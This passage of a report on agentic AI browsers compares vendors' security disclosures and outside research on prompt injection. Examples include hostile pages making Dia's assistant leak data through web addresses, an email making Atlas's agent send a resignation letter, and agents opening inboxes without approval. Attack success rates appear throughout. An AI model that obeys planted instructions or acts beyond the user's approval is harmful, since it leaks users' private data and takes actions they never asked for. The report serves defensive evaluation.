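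A newer Microsoft agent, Copilot Cowork, can also browse in Edge with the user's logins. It works in a hidden tab while the user follows its progress through chat updates and a side panel, according to *Copilot Cowork browser use* (Nopanen, 2026). The feature is off by default for organisations. Microsoft recommends close monitoring, which is harder with a hidden tab than with Browse with Copilot, where users can watch every click in a visible tab.

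Opera opened Neon to all paying subscribers in December 2025. That same week, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned of a "good chance" that nobody would ever properly mitigate prompt injection, as Gizmodo's *Opera Wants $20 a Month for Its New AI Browser* reported. The agency advised that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Prospective Neon subscribers could hardly apply that advice, because Opera had not estimated the remaining risk.

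On 31 March 2026 Opera added a connector to Neon that lets AI programs from other companies read and act in the user's live browser session (Benavides García, 2026, *Opera Neon now supports MCP Connector that let you control the browser*). Adversa AI notes that the functions for navigating and filling in forms are off by default. Opera's own browsing agent still requires a subscription, but since August people have been able to connect their own agents for free (Benavides García, 2026, *Your AI agents can use Opera Neon free of charge*). For these users, safety depends partly on a model and an agent that Opera did not choose.

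The free plan also includes an AI chat that can summarise pages, according to Opera's *Neon, for you and your agents*. Brave's attack started with a summary, so free users would benefit from knowing whether this chat can open other pages. In November 2026, Opera began letting users create browser extensions by describing them in a chat, according to AlternativeTo's *Opera now lets anyone build browser extensions by chatting with its AI* (2026).

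Opera's list of Neon news up to 12 August 2026 has only two items labelled as security, both from October 2025. Opera wrote them before it added the connector, the free plan and the option to choose Llama and Qwen, two further families of AI models.

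## Notices after a flaw is fixed: Dia

Opera announced Neon's flaw in a one-off blog post. The Browser Company created a permanent page for notices of fixed flaws in October 2025, a few days after it opened Dia to all Mac users. The notices are precise, but the two known entries with formal severity scores concern misleading windows, not AI. The most informative case is a flaw in Dia's web-fetching feature that could have leaked private data without the assistant clicking or typing anything.

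### Was Dia an agentic browser in June 2025?

The Browser Company released Dia on 11 June 2025 as an invitation-only beta for Mac. Users typed a question into the address bar, and the assistant could search the web, compare open tabs or help write an email based on the user's calendar and browsing, according to TechRadar's *AI comes to the URL with a new web browser*. The Verge reported that the developers had found ways to store the important parts of the sites a user visited and feed them into every chat.

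TestingCatalog noted that Dia's assistant could not yet fill in forms or click buttons. Dia was therefore not an agentic browser at that point, but closer to a chatbot with unusually good access to its user's browsing.

Before the end of 2025, Dia gained some features that take actions for the user, though the exact date is unclear. In the conference talk *From Arc to Dia*, Mody (2025), the company's head of AI engineering, described tools that fill in forms, schedule events and write emails. Users can read the data in plain text and confirm it before Dia writes it to a form, and there is a similar step for events and emails. Mody said this "doesn't prevent a prompt injection", but it gives the user a chance to notice one.

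It is harder to establish how far Dia can act now. Adversa AI's *Dia Browser Agent Security Risks* describes an agentic mode in which the user must approve every action that changes something. Tabbit, a rival browser, advertised in mid-2026 that Dia had "no agent mode". Tabbit has an interest in saying so, and may only mean that Dia does not carry out long tasks alone. Adversa AI's profile also needs some caution, since it labels the same overall risk score "Critical" in one place and "low" in another.

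A browser that mostly reads needs less documentation of some kinds. If it cannot buy anything, for example, its documentation doesn't need to cover how often it asks before a purchase. But it still needs tests against hostile pages, because Trail of Bits counts any tool that brings outside content into the chat as a route for prompt injection. Whether the assistant can also send information out matters most.

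### Privacy promises at launch

The company's early assurances were about data handling. AI News reported that its chief technology officer, Hursh Agrawal, said Dia encrypted all user data and stored it on the device, and that the company wiped any data sent to the cloud after milliseconds of processing. According to TechRadar, the company also promised that Dia would not send browsing data to outside providers unless a task required it. That exception is large, because the assistant usually has to send a page's content to an AI model to answer a question about it.

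In *Welcome to Dia*, a page for new users, The Browser Company makes a promise that is more useful for security, which is that Dia will not keep or use what is on banking, health and other sensitive sites unless told otherwise. If this works, a hostile page cannot make the assistant reveal a bank balance it never read. The promise does not mention email, although the attacks on Comet had targeted users' inboxes.

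### The security bulletin

MacRumors' *AI Browser Dia Launches Publicly on Mac* (2025) reported the general release on 9 October. Six days later, The Browser Company's head of security introduced the *Dia Security Bulletin* (2025) and named prompt injection first among the new risks of an AI browser. The page was to carry advisories, notices of numbered flaws, security-related release notes and updates for businesses. New entries would appear when users or administrators needed to act.

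That rule suits ordinary software flaws, which users fix by installing an update. It suits AI flaws less well because a company can often repair them on its own servers, without users having to do anything.

The entry of 20 November 2025 is a good example of the format. It describes a flaw listed as CVE-2025-13132 in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. A website could fill the whole screen without the usual notification, so a malicious site could draw a fake address bar and pass itself off as another site. The flaw affected Dia on macOS before version 1.6, and updating fixed it. The company credited the researcher @frozzipies, who had reported it through the bug bounty.

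The company rated the flaw "High", scoring it 7.5 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). On version 3.1 of this scale, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high and scores of 9.0 or higher are critical. The score combines eight judgements, each with a fixed weight.

| Judgement | Rating for this flaw | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker can be | Anywhere on the network | 0.85 |
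| Complexity of the attack | Low | 0.77 |
| Access the attacker needs beforehand | None | 0.85 |
| Whether the victim must do something | Yes | 0.62 |
| Whether the harm spreads beyond the flawed component | Yes | Multiplies the total by 1.08 |
| Loss of confidentiality | None | 0 |
| Loss of integrity (what the user sees or stores is no longer trustworthy) | High | 0.56 |
| Loss of availability | None | 0 |

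The first four weights give the exploitability, and the last three give the impact. For this flaw:

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 ≈ 2.835

impact = 7.52 × (0.56 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.56 − 0.02)^15 ≈ 3.993

score = 1.08 × (2.835 + 3.993) ≈ 7.374, which the standard rounds up to 7.4

The company's score of 7.5 is therefore slightly too high. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-13132* (2025) lists 7.4 for the same ratings. The difference doesn't matter in practice, but an outsider could find it because the company published its ratings along with the score. Nobody could check Opera's "low-risk" rating for Neon's flaw in this way.

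A CVSS base score measures severity, not the likelihood of an attack. For this flaw, which is rated "High", Exploit Intel also lists a forecast 0.03% chance that attackers will use it within 30 days. CVSS is a particularly poor fit for prompt injection because it has only two settings for complexity, so it cannot distinguish an attack that works once in ten attempts from one that works once in a hundred.

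A second numbered flaw followed in January 2026. It let an attacker display a trusted site's name in the title of a custom-sized window, according to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-15032* (2026), and Dia 1.9.0 fixed it. The flaw also scored 7.4 on the standard scale, but China's national vulnerability database rated it only "Medium", according to James Brine's *CNNVD-202601-2771 Information* (2026).

### What a bulletin leaves unanswered

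The November entry fully answers one of the six questions, the one about which flaws were found and whether the company fixed them. It partly answers who did the testing by crediting an outside researcher. It contains nothing on what Dia's assistant can do, when it asks for approval, how it performed in tests or what risk remains.

More entries of this kind would not fill those gaps, because each one responds to a known flaw. The Browser Company's *Keeping Dia Secure* says that independent firms fully assess the browser every year, including by reviewing its code and trying to exploit it. The company publishes notable findings "when appropriate", so readers cannot tell whether an audit found nothing notable or its findings went unpublished. Comet's users were in a similar position before Perplexity's audit became public.

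Still, an official bulletin is useful for the flaws it does cover. OffSeq's *CVE-2025-13132*, a page on a threat-monitoring site, wrongly stated that no fix was available for the fullscreen flaw. Anyone who checked the company's bulletin would have known to install version 1.6.

The company has been less prompt with some other security news. In June 2026, Dia 1.34.1 patched 429 vulnerabilities by updating Chromium, the open-source software that Google also uses to build Chrome. Sudhanshu K (2026) found that the official changelog did not yet include the update, and relied instead on a volunteer's notes on Reddit. Yet The Browser Company's *Release Log* records changes as small as a new way to drag windows.

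### The flaw in web fetching

On 4 March 2026, AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, recorded a flaw in the feature that let Dia's assistant fetch web pages. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the assistant put a user's sensitive information into a web address. The company first tried to detect such attacks. When that failed, it removed the feature and redesigned it.

Fetching a page can leak private data even though it changes nothing in the user's accounts. The website receives the full address, which can contain private data, as in one of the attacks from Comet's audit. OpenAI notes that sites commonly log these addresses. In its advice on designing agents, OpenAI explains that an attacker needs a way to influence the system and a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link. An assistant that reads hostile pages, has access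 to private data and can fetch addresses gives an attacker both.

The confirmation steps that Mody described would not have stopped this, because they cover forms, events and emails, while his own example of an attack used a web address. Asking the user to approve every fetch would help little, since one research question can require many pages and few people would check each address.

Mody had also explained why the simpler technical defences are not enough. Developers can mark page content as untrusted, but an attacker can get around the markers "quite trivially". Giving the user's instructions and the page content separate roles helps, but there are "no guarantees".

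The redesigned feature works on a different principle, which AVID calls URL provenance. Whether Dia may open an address now depends on where the address came from. Adversa AI reports that the new version rejects addresses constructed by an attacker. This is more promising than detection because it can work even after the model has been fooled. Tabstack's *Hardening AI Web Agents* reaches the same conclusion about Tabstack's own agent after a similar flaw, and describes the decision to limit what could leave the system. Such rules can also have gaps. Willison (2026) reported one in a comparable rule at Anthropic, so Dia's redesign needs testing too.

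AVID credits Dia itself with reporting the flaw. According to Adversa AI, the company's bulletin page describes both the leak and the redesign. Adversa AI also says the company removed the feature "pre-beta", but doesn't make clear whether that means before a beta of the feature or before Dia's first beta in June 2025. Either way, the flaw probably never reached ordinary users.

If so, the company deserves credit for this notice. Its own rule did not require an entry, because users had nothing to install, and an account of a failed defence can help other developers avoid repeating it. But the AVID record is much less detailed than the entry for the fullscreen flaw. It has no severity score, no attack success rate for either version and no test of the redesign.

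A company can also warn users before anyone finds a flaw. When Anthropic released a web-fetching tool for developers in September 2025, it warned in the documentation that combining untrusted pages with sensitive data could leak the data (Willison, 2025). It recommended using the tool only in trusted environments or with non-sensitive data. Dia's users could not realistically follow that advice, since a browser has to open untrusted pages, but a similar warning could have helped them decide which tabs to share with the assistant.

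### What a SOC 2 report attests

The Browser Company also offers businesses a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor assesses a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants maintains the standard. A Type I report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months.

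In January 2026, The Browser Company's *Dia is built for work* said that the Type I attestation was complete and Type II was "in observation", meaning the test period was under way. Customers could request the report by email. By August, Adversa AI had listed a Type II attestation.

An auditor might check that only certain employees can reach the company's servers and that managers regularly review their access. These checks matter because Dia sends page content through those servers. But a prompt injection attack exploits the access that the user gave the assistant, so the attacker doesn't need to break into the company. The assistant can send an email's contents to a stranger while every control in the audit works as designed. Adversa AI is therefore too generous when it cites the attestation to support Dia's monitoring score.

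### Documentation since the Atlassian purchase

The bulletin page appeared in the month Atlassian closed its $610 million purchase of The Browser Company. The Browser Company connected the page to Dia's general release, so Atlassian may have had little to do with it.

Much of the later documentation is for employers. Administrators can switch off all AI features on chosen websites, which could keep the assistant away from an employer's most sensitive systems. Dia's developer also has agreements under which its AI suppliers retain no data. Own the Browser's *Dia*, a security vendor's review, found the instructions for administrators limited. It also reported that Dia's documentation describes hiding passwords and "irreversible action buttons" from the agent. This could be a stronger safeguard than a confirmation step, depending on which buttons the developer considers irreversible.

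The privacy terms are now more detailed and somewhat less reassuring than the launch promises. The Browser Company's *Privacy Policy* (2026), in force since 9 April, allows the company to collect users' content to improve Dia unless they opt out. This content includes the pages they visit and their questions to the assistant. Such collection is hard to reconcile with Agrawal's description of deletion within milliseconds, unless that referred only to the processing needed to answer a question.

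As of August 2026, Adversa AI had found no public red-team report on Dia's AI features. In September, Atlassian's chief executive, Mike Cannon-Brookes, described Dia as "a doer, not a browser" (Cubbins, *We're building a doer, not a browser*, 2026). Dia 1.52.0, released on 8 October, made it easier to connect the assistant to outside tools (Releasebot, *dia Updates & Release Notes*, 2026).

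## Relying on a safety document written for something else

The Browser Company published notices about Dia itself. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas on 21 October 2025, it instead referred readers to the system card for ChatGPT agent, a different product it had released in July. Readers had to work out which of the card's results still applied to Atlas. Users of browsers built on another company's AI model have the same problem, because the closest thing to test results is often the model's card.

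### The launch of Atlas

In the launch post, OpenAI listed four safeguards for the agent in Atlas. It could not run code in the browser, download files or install extensions. It could not access other programs or the user's files. It would pause on certain sensitive sites, such as those of financial institutions, to make sure the user was watching. Users could also run it in a logged-out mode, without access to their accounts.

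OpenAI warned that hidden instructions could still make the agent steal data from logged-in sites. It cited the July card and "thousands of hours of focused red-teaming" as evidence of testing. The card's red-teaming section doesn't include a number of hours, and the launch post has no test results for Atlas.

Simon Willison, a software developer who had been writing about prompt injection for three years, complained in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) that the launch post had "mostly punted" his biggest question to the July card. In his first post on Atlas, he had written that the main defence seemed to be a user who carefully watched the agent at all times.

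Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, published a longer statement on social media on 22 October, and OpenAI pointed Fortune (2025) to it when asked for comment. Stuckey wrote that for this launch OpenAI had done extensive red teaming, trained the model in new ways to ignore malicious instructions, and added systems to detect and block attacks. He called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem". He recommended using logged-out mode for tasks that did not need the user's accounts, and otherwise limiting the agent to narrow tasks on very trusted sites.

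This advice was better than the launch post's, but Stuckey gave no attack success rate. His mention of red teaming "for this launch" suggests that OpenAI had results newer than the July card's and kept them private, as Perplexity did with Comet's audit.

Willison tried to trigger Watch Mode, which is meant to pause the agent on sensitive sites, on GitHub and an online banking site, but the agent kept going after he switched to another application. One quick trial cannot show how often Watch Mode failed, and OpenAI may not have classed those sites as sensitive. The July card does not settle the matter because it describes Watch Mode without measuring its reliability.

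### Which of the July results apply to Atlas

| | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Atlas, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the browser runs | On a remote computer | On the user's Mac |
| Logins | The user logs in when a task requires it | The user's existing logins, except in logged-out mode |
| ChatGPT's memory | Off, to protect it from injected instructions | Built in, with optional memories of visited sites |
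| Running code | In a terminal with restricted network access | Not allowed in the browser |
| Examples of sites that trigger Watch Mode | Email and banking | Financial institutions |

The results on biological misuse, jailbreaks and disallowed content depend least on the browser. They should apply to Atlas if it used the same model, but OpenAI did not name the model in the launch post, and Stuckey's remark about new training suggests the model had changed.

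The prompt injection scores are harder to apply to Atlas. OpenAI tested the model in a visual browser, so the scores are a rough guide to how often a similar model would resist a hostile page in Atlas, but a successful attack could do more damage there. The lowest score, 67%, was for attacks that required the agent to fetch private data, and an agent in Atlas could reach much more of it because the user was already logged in to many sites.

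The same applies to mistakes and risky requests. ChatGPT agent refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers, compared with 98% for the version of Operator built on o3. A lapse matters more in a browser that may already be logged in to the user's bank. The agent also passed all eight of OpenAI's manual tests of whether it would share sensitive data by mistake. With so few tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31% (at 95% confidence), even for the product that OpenAI tested.

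Two of the July safeguards did not carry over to Atlas. The terminal's network restrictions were unnecessary because Atlas could not run code, which was itself an improvement in safety. The safeguard on memory was also dropped, which made Atlas less safe, and OpenAI now advertised memory as a reason to use the browser.

### Later documents about Atlas

OpenAI's most detailed account of Atlas's security came two months after the launch. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an AI model that OpenAI trained to attack the browser agent. The attacking model proposes a planted instruction and sends it to a simulator, which returns the agent's likely reasoning and actions. It then revises the attack and tries again, several times if necessary. Outside attackers can't see the agent's full reasoning, so OpenAI has an advantage in finding flaws first.

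One attack it found used a malicious email. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the model against the attacks and gave it to all Atlas users. It also reported attack strategies that had not come up in its human red teaming, so the testing behind the July card had probably missed them. However, OpenAI published no attack success rate for either version, so readers could not tell how much the update had helped.

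Atlas kept changing. An update in February 2026 made its agent more persistent at tedious tasks such as going through hundreds of emails, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes. Any of those emails could contain a planted instruction, and Stuckey had advised users against broad requests about their inboxes. By June, Atlas ran on GPT-5.5, according to *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026), whereas the July card covered a model from the o3 family.

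OpenAI appears not to have published a system card for Atlas before closing it in August 2026. The replacement in the ChatGPT desktop app supports downloads during agentic work, according to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. Atlas's agent could not download files at launch, so even the short list of safeguards in the launch post does not describe the replacement.

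### Is the model's card enough?

OpenAI at least made both the model and the browser. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their Index depended on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and that few companies outside the big AI laboratories and China ran their own. A browser maker that buys in its model could defend its lack of test results as follows:

1. The model decides what the agent does.
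2. The model's developer has tested the model.
3. Therefore the tests cover the browser.

Relying on a model's safety document is partly justified. A large laboratory can test a model far more thoroughly than a small browser company could. In the BrowseSafe++ tests, the choice of model also affected attack success more than adding a detector did.

But the first premise is only partly true, because control is divided. When Comet runs on Claude, Anthropic trains the model, while Perplexity decides which parts of a page reach the model, which tools it can use and when the browser asks for approval. Staufer and colleagues point out that OpenAI can coordinate safety across all of ChatGPT agent because it controls everything from the model to the finished product, whereas most chat agents depend on someone else's model and can't do the same. This limit also applies to browsers that run on another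 company's model.

Comet also shows how hard it is to apply results from a document written for something else. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* tested Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, includes results for Sonnet 4.6 as a comparison. When Sonnet 4.6 reasoned before acting, attacks on it in a browser succeeded in 50.7% of attempts without Anthropic's safeguards and 23.6% with them. Comet has its own safeguards, including BrowseSafe, so the attack success rate in Comet could be close to either figure or well below both.

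The second premise depends on which tests the developer ran. Chen and colleagues found that unrevised attacks succeeded in 0.49% of tasks against GPT-5.5, the lowest rate of the seven models in BrowseSafe++, and in 2.05% against Claude Sonnet 5. When the attacker could revise its instructions, the rates rose to 65% for GPT-5.5 and 31% for Sonnet 5. A browser maker that used the unrevised results to choose between the two would have picked GPT-5.5, the model more vulnerable to attackers who revise their instructions.

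### One model in several web agents

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would also require a model to resist attacks about equally well in any browser. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Harness Matters* by running seven models in six open-source harnesses on 505 attack tasks. A harness is the software around a model that shows it web pages, organises its planning and carries out its clicks. The tasks covered harmful requests from the user, prompt injection, and deceptive page design such as misleading pop-ups.

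An agent can fail to carry out an attacker's instruction simply because it is bad at using websites. To avoid counting this as a defence, Wu and colleagues paired every attack with a harmless task that required the same interaction. If an attack failed but the agent could do the harmless task, they counted a successful defence. If the agent failed at both, they left the case out. The defence rate was therefore:

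defence rate = successful defences ÷ (successful defences + successful attacks)

| Model | Lowest defence rate | Highest defence rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69% (SeeAct) | 92% (Skyvern 1.0) |
| GPT-5.2 | 68% (Browser Use, with screenshots) | 85% (Skyvern 1.0) |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 51% (Skyvern 2.0) | 82% (Agent-E) |
| GPT-4o | 43% (Skyvern 2.0) | 84% (Agent-E) |

Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded more than three times as often in SeeAct as in Skyvern 1.0. The harness mattered about as much as the model, with average defence rates ranging from 58% to 80% across harnesses and from 58% to 77% across models.

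Wu and colleagues then used a logistic regression to separate the influences on each outcome. In simplified form:

log-odds of a defence = harness + model + (harness × model) + kind of attack + task

The term in brackets captures effects specific to one pairing of harness and model. This term and the separate terms for harness and model were all highly significant (p < 10⁻⁴⁵ for all three). Because of these pairing effects, a reader can't simply adjust a model's published score by a fixed amount for each browser, and even the ranking of models can change. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average of the seven models, but in Agent-E it did worse than GPT-4o, a much older model.

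Some failures required no malicious text. In one example, an agent filled in a credit card field on a page for choosing courses, apparently because it took the field to be part of the form. SeeAct took unsafe actions about as often on tasks with no planted instruction (50.0%) as on tasks with one (49.4%). A test of whether the model ignores planted instructions would not reveal this weakness.

These percentages do not apply directly to commercial products, because the harnesses are open-source projects, not the browsers that Perplexity or Opera sell, and almost a third of the tasks involved a malicious user. Wu and colleagues also tested two commercial systems in which the developer supplied both the model and the harness. Attacks succeeded 15% of the time against Google's system and 17% against Anthropic's, compared with 33% across the open-source combinations. This is consistent with the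 idea that controlling both parts helps prevent attacks, although the models also differed.

Studies of other kinds of agent support the same conclusion. In *HarnessRisk* (2026), switching harnesses changed the attack success rate against the same model by more than a factor of four. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), an automated attacker got GPT-5.5 to comply with 2% of harmful requests when the model ran alone, and with 38% to 60% when it ran inside scientific agents. A harness can also make a model useless. *GapLeak* (2026) had to drop GPT-5.4 Mini from its tests in Agent-E because the model refused every task there. That combination would have looked perfectly safe without a check like the paired tasks in *Harness Matters*.

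### Anthropic's figures for Claude in Chrome

Anthropic makes both the Claude models and a browser extension, Claude in Chrome. It has published attack success rates for them since the extension's pilot in August 2025. These figures show how much one model's rate can change with the safeguards and the test design.

| Published | Test | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
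| August 2025 | 123 test cases, with the agent acting without approval | Not specified beside the figures | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| May 2026 | Attacks from professional red-teamers, 129 environments, 10 attempts each | Opus 4.8, with reasoning | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| August 2026 | Attacks from professional red-teamers | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |

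Willison (2025) called 11.2%, the first of the rates measured with safeguards, "a catastrophic failure rate". In November 2025 Anthropic published results for four models with no safeguards, with the original safeguards and with improved ones. The original safeguards barely helped Opus 4.5, lowering the rate from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the improved ones lowered it to 1.4%. So a scanner that a browser maker truthfully lists among its safeguards may do almost nothing.

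The tests also became harder. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that the company retired its original test because none of the attacks in it succeeded against its newest models. On the newer test, attacks against Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 succeeded in 16.7% of cases, about twelve times the 1.4% that Anthropic had reported that month. Anthropic had also changed its grading and the model's reasoning settings, so not all of the difference comes from stronger attacks. Even so, anyone relying on the 1.4% figure would have badly underestimated the risk from newer attacks.

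Anthropic has published two attack success rates for Opus 4.8. Its safety page gives a rate below 0.08% for known attack techniques. The system card gives a rate with safeguards of 0.5% of attempts, at least six times as high, and reports that at least one of the ten attempts succeeded in 3.9% of the environments. Both rates can be correct, but the card is more useful because Anthropic describes the test in enough detail for readers to interpret the result. Anthropic also discloses there that the red-teamers developed their attacks against the previous model, Opus 4.7, so the test may have missed weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8.

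Opus 5's attack success rate of zero also depends on two layers of protection in Anthropic's own software, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. One layer scans incoming content and the other blocks dangerous actions. A rival browser that used Opus 5 without them would start from an attack success rate of nearly 4%. Even with them, zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with attacks succeeding in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios.

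Safeguards that work in a browser may also do little elsewhere. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 on tasks that gave it control of a computer's whole graphical interface, safeguards reduced the success rate of single attack attempts only from 7.1% to 5.1%. They made no significant difference when the attacker had 200 attempts.

None of these tests covers ordinary flaws in the extension's code. In December 2025, researchers at Koi reported that an attacker who could run code on one of Anthropic's web addresses could send Claude instructions as though the user had typed them. Anthropic fixed the flaw on 15 January 2026, according to VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks*. Even a model that perfectly distinguished the user's words from a web page's would have been vulnerable, because the extension presented the attacker's words as the user's.

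### Format or content?

Anthropic published its November 2025 results in a blog post, but a prospective user can learn more about prompt injection from them than from some system cards. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use has no attack success rate. OpenAI's July card has several, but for a different product from Atlas. A reviewer who checked only for a system card would credit Google's card and overlook Anthropic's post.

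The content of a safety document matters more than its format. Users of an agentic browser need test results for that browser in its current configuration, along with the number and kind of attacks used. OpenAI could have provided this for Atlas by repeating its prompt injection tests in the new browser and adding the scores to the launch post.

A system card can cover products in one chapter and focus on the model in another, so readers have to check what each chapter covers. Anthropic tested browser products for one chapter of the Opus 4.8 card, but the alignment chapter focused on the model and excluded differences caused by Anthropic's apps or outside safeguards.

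A formal card still has advantages over a good blog post. Anthropic publishes one with every major model release, so readers know when to expect it and can notice if Anthropic drops a familiar test. A company can more easily let a blog series lapse, as Microsoft appears to have done with its promised results on spotlighting. A card's broad scope also makes it harder to report only flattering results. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic reported that the model was less robust than its predecessor in several agentic settings, which few companies would volunteer in a launch post.

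Cards are also easier to cite and correct. Anthropic's card is dated, and its changelog records a correction made six days after publication. OpenAI spread its information about Atlas across a launch post, an executive's social media statement, a security post and release notes, so a user who wanted the current position had to find all four and work out which parts were out of date.

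## What outside researchers could and could not find out

OpenAI and Perplexity never published attack success rates for Atlas or Comet as complete products, but outside researchers did. They could see what an agent did in a particular test, but usually not why, or whether it would do the same a month later.

### Using the product

The simplest method is to open an account, try the settings and give the agent tasks. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) did this with five agents from OpenAI and Anthropic in May and June 2026. Four asked the user for approval at least some of the time. The exception was ChatGPT's agent mode, which works in a remote browser. They found no way to set permissions for that browser, and the agent opened Gmail without asking, although this required permission outside agent mode.

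This does not necessarily contradict the 91% confirmation rate in OpenAI's July 2025 card, because OpenAI may not count opening an inbox as an action that needs confirmation.

Trying a product can also expose a setting that does not do what its label suggests. Anthropic's Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even with its "Needs approval" option on. Michael and Roesner confirmed this in the browser's log, where the request was tagged as requiring no approval. They had no such log for OpenAI's agents, so they judged those by the results of each task. They could not see the internal rules of any of the five.

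### Watching network traffic

Researchers can learn more by routing a browser's traffic through a program on their own computer, which decrypts and saves each request before passing it on. In *Big Help or Big Brother?*, Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) used this method on AI assistants that people add to Chrome as extensions. An early version of the paper covers ten assistants. UC Davis, where several of the researchers work, lists nine for the version presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, leaving out Wiseone.

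The researchers visited 20 websites with each assistant. Half were public, and half were private pages, such as a health portal and an email account, where the researchers logged in as themselves. On each site, they asked the assistant to summarize the page and then to answer a question about it.

An assistant called Merlin sent its servers what the user had typed into forms, including a social security number on a US tax site, and sent users' questions to Google Analytics. Another assistant, Harpa, collected full health records and private messages, despite a statement on its Chrome extension store page that it did not collect or sell user data. Perplexity's extension apparently sent only a page's address. Perplexity's server then fetched the page itself, so it could not read anything behind a login.

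Vekaria and colleagues also tested whether the assistants built profiles of their users. They posed as a rich young man from southern California who liked horses, revealed these traits through searches or browsing, and then asked the assistants yes-or-no questions about them. They concluded that four assistants had profiled the user on all five traits when the traits were revealed through searches. But two of the four, Sider and Monica, had also answered "yes" on age and interests in a control test where the user had revealed nothing. Those answers may have been guesses, so the evidence of profiling is weaker for these two traits.

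This method cannot follow data beyond the company's server. The researchers deleted their account history between experiments, but they acknowledge that a company might have kept a copy. Their results don't apply to Comet or Atlas, which are different products, but the method can be used on both. It could help settle the class action over the page addresses that Comet allegedly sends to Perplexity, though that would require recorded traffic from the version in dispute.

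### Building test pages

Researchers can build their own websites to find out what an agent reads and does on a page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven browsers this way in January and February 2026 for *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*. Some of their pages contained a frame, which is a page displayed inside another page, as many advertisements are. The same-origin policy should keep the two pages apart when they come from different sites.

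| Product | Read a frame from another site | Read a tab from another site | Typed on the page at the user's request | Typed on the page at the page's request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas in agent mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
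| Brave's Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

Roesner and Kohlbrenner showed that on Atlas a page could steal information from a frame inside it, and a frame could steal information from the page around it. Chrome, Claude in Chrome and Comet gave their agents the access that such an attack needs, but the researchers found no planted instruction that worked on them. The researchers had not tried to develop a sophisticated one, so a "No" in the last column means only that a simple attempt failed.

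The other negative results are also hard to interpret. An agent may fail to read a frame because the browser never passes the frame to the model, or because the model declines to use it. Only withholding the frame from the model would still protect it against a cleverer attack. In Firefox, the researchers could read the exact text the browser sent to the model, so they knew the browser had left the frame out. For most of the other browsers, they had to infer the cause from the agent's answers.

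Copilot told Roesner and Kohlbrenner that it could not control anything on a website. They appear to have tested Edge without turning on Actions in Edge, Microsoft's opt-in agent, so the table probably understates what Edge could do.

Some products changed during the study. Gemini could not type on pages in early tests, but it could after Google released auto browse in late January. Atlas's ordinary chat sometimes included text from frames at first but later did not. Researchers can avoid this problem with open-source software by sticking to one version. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to recognise browsing agents, did this with two of its seven agents. The other five were commercial products, including Atlas and Comet. *FP-Agent* left out Project Mariner, which could not complete the test tasks.

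Closed browsers are also slow to test. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* describes an experiment in which the user first dealt with private information on one page and then did an ordinary task on another. The second page contained a planted instruction to copy the private information onto that page. The researchers combined ten kinds of private page with five kinds of hostile page. They ran each of the 50 combinations 100 times on open-source browsers, but only three times on Comet and Atlas, because a person had to operate those two.

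Three runs reveal very little about any one combination. Two successes in three are compatible with a true rate anywhere between 9% and 99% (at 95% confidence). Adding up all 150 runs gives a more useful result:

| Browser and model | Successful attacks, of 150 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas with GPT-5.5 | 99 | 66% |
| Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92 | 61% |
| Comet with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 67% |

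For Atlas, the same calculation gives a range of roughly 58% to 74%. But the average covers pages with very different success rates. Attacks succeeded in 29 of 30 runs when the hostile page was a Google Form and in 12 of 30 when it was on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

These figures are the closest thing to a public attack success rate for either browser. They come from tests that used imitation websites and handwritten attacks. On the open-source browsers, attacks refined by software usually did better. Comet had resisted Roesner and Kohlbrenner's simple attack a few months earlier, so one such failure is little evidence that a browser is safe.

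### Brave's October findings and Trail of Bits' study

Some researchers set out to show that an attack was possible but did not measure how often it worked. After their first Comet report, Chaikin and Sahib published two more attacks in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* on 21 October 2025.

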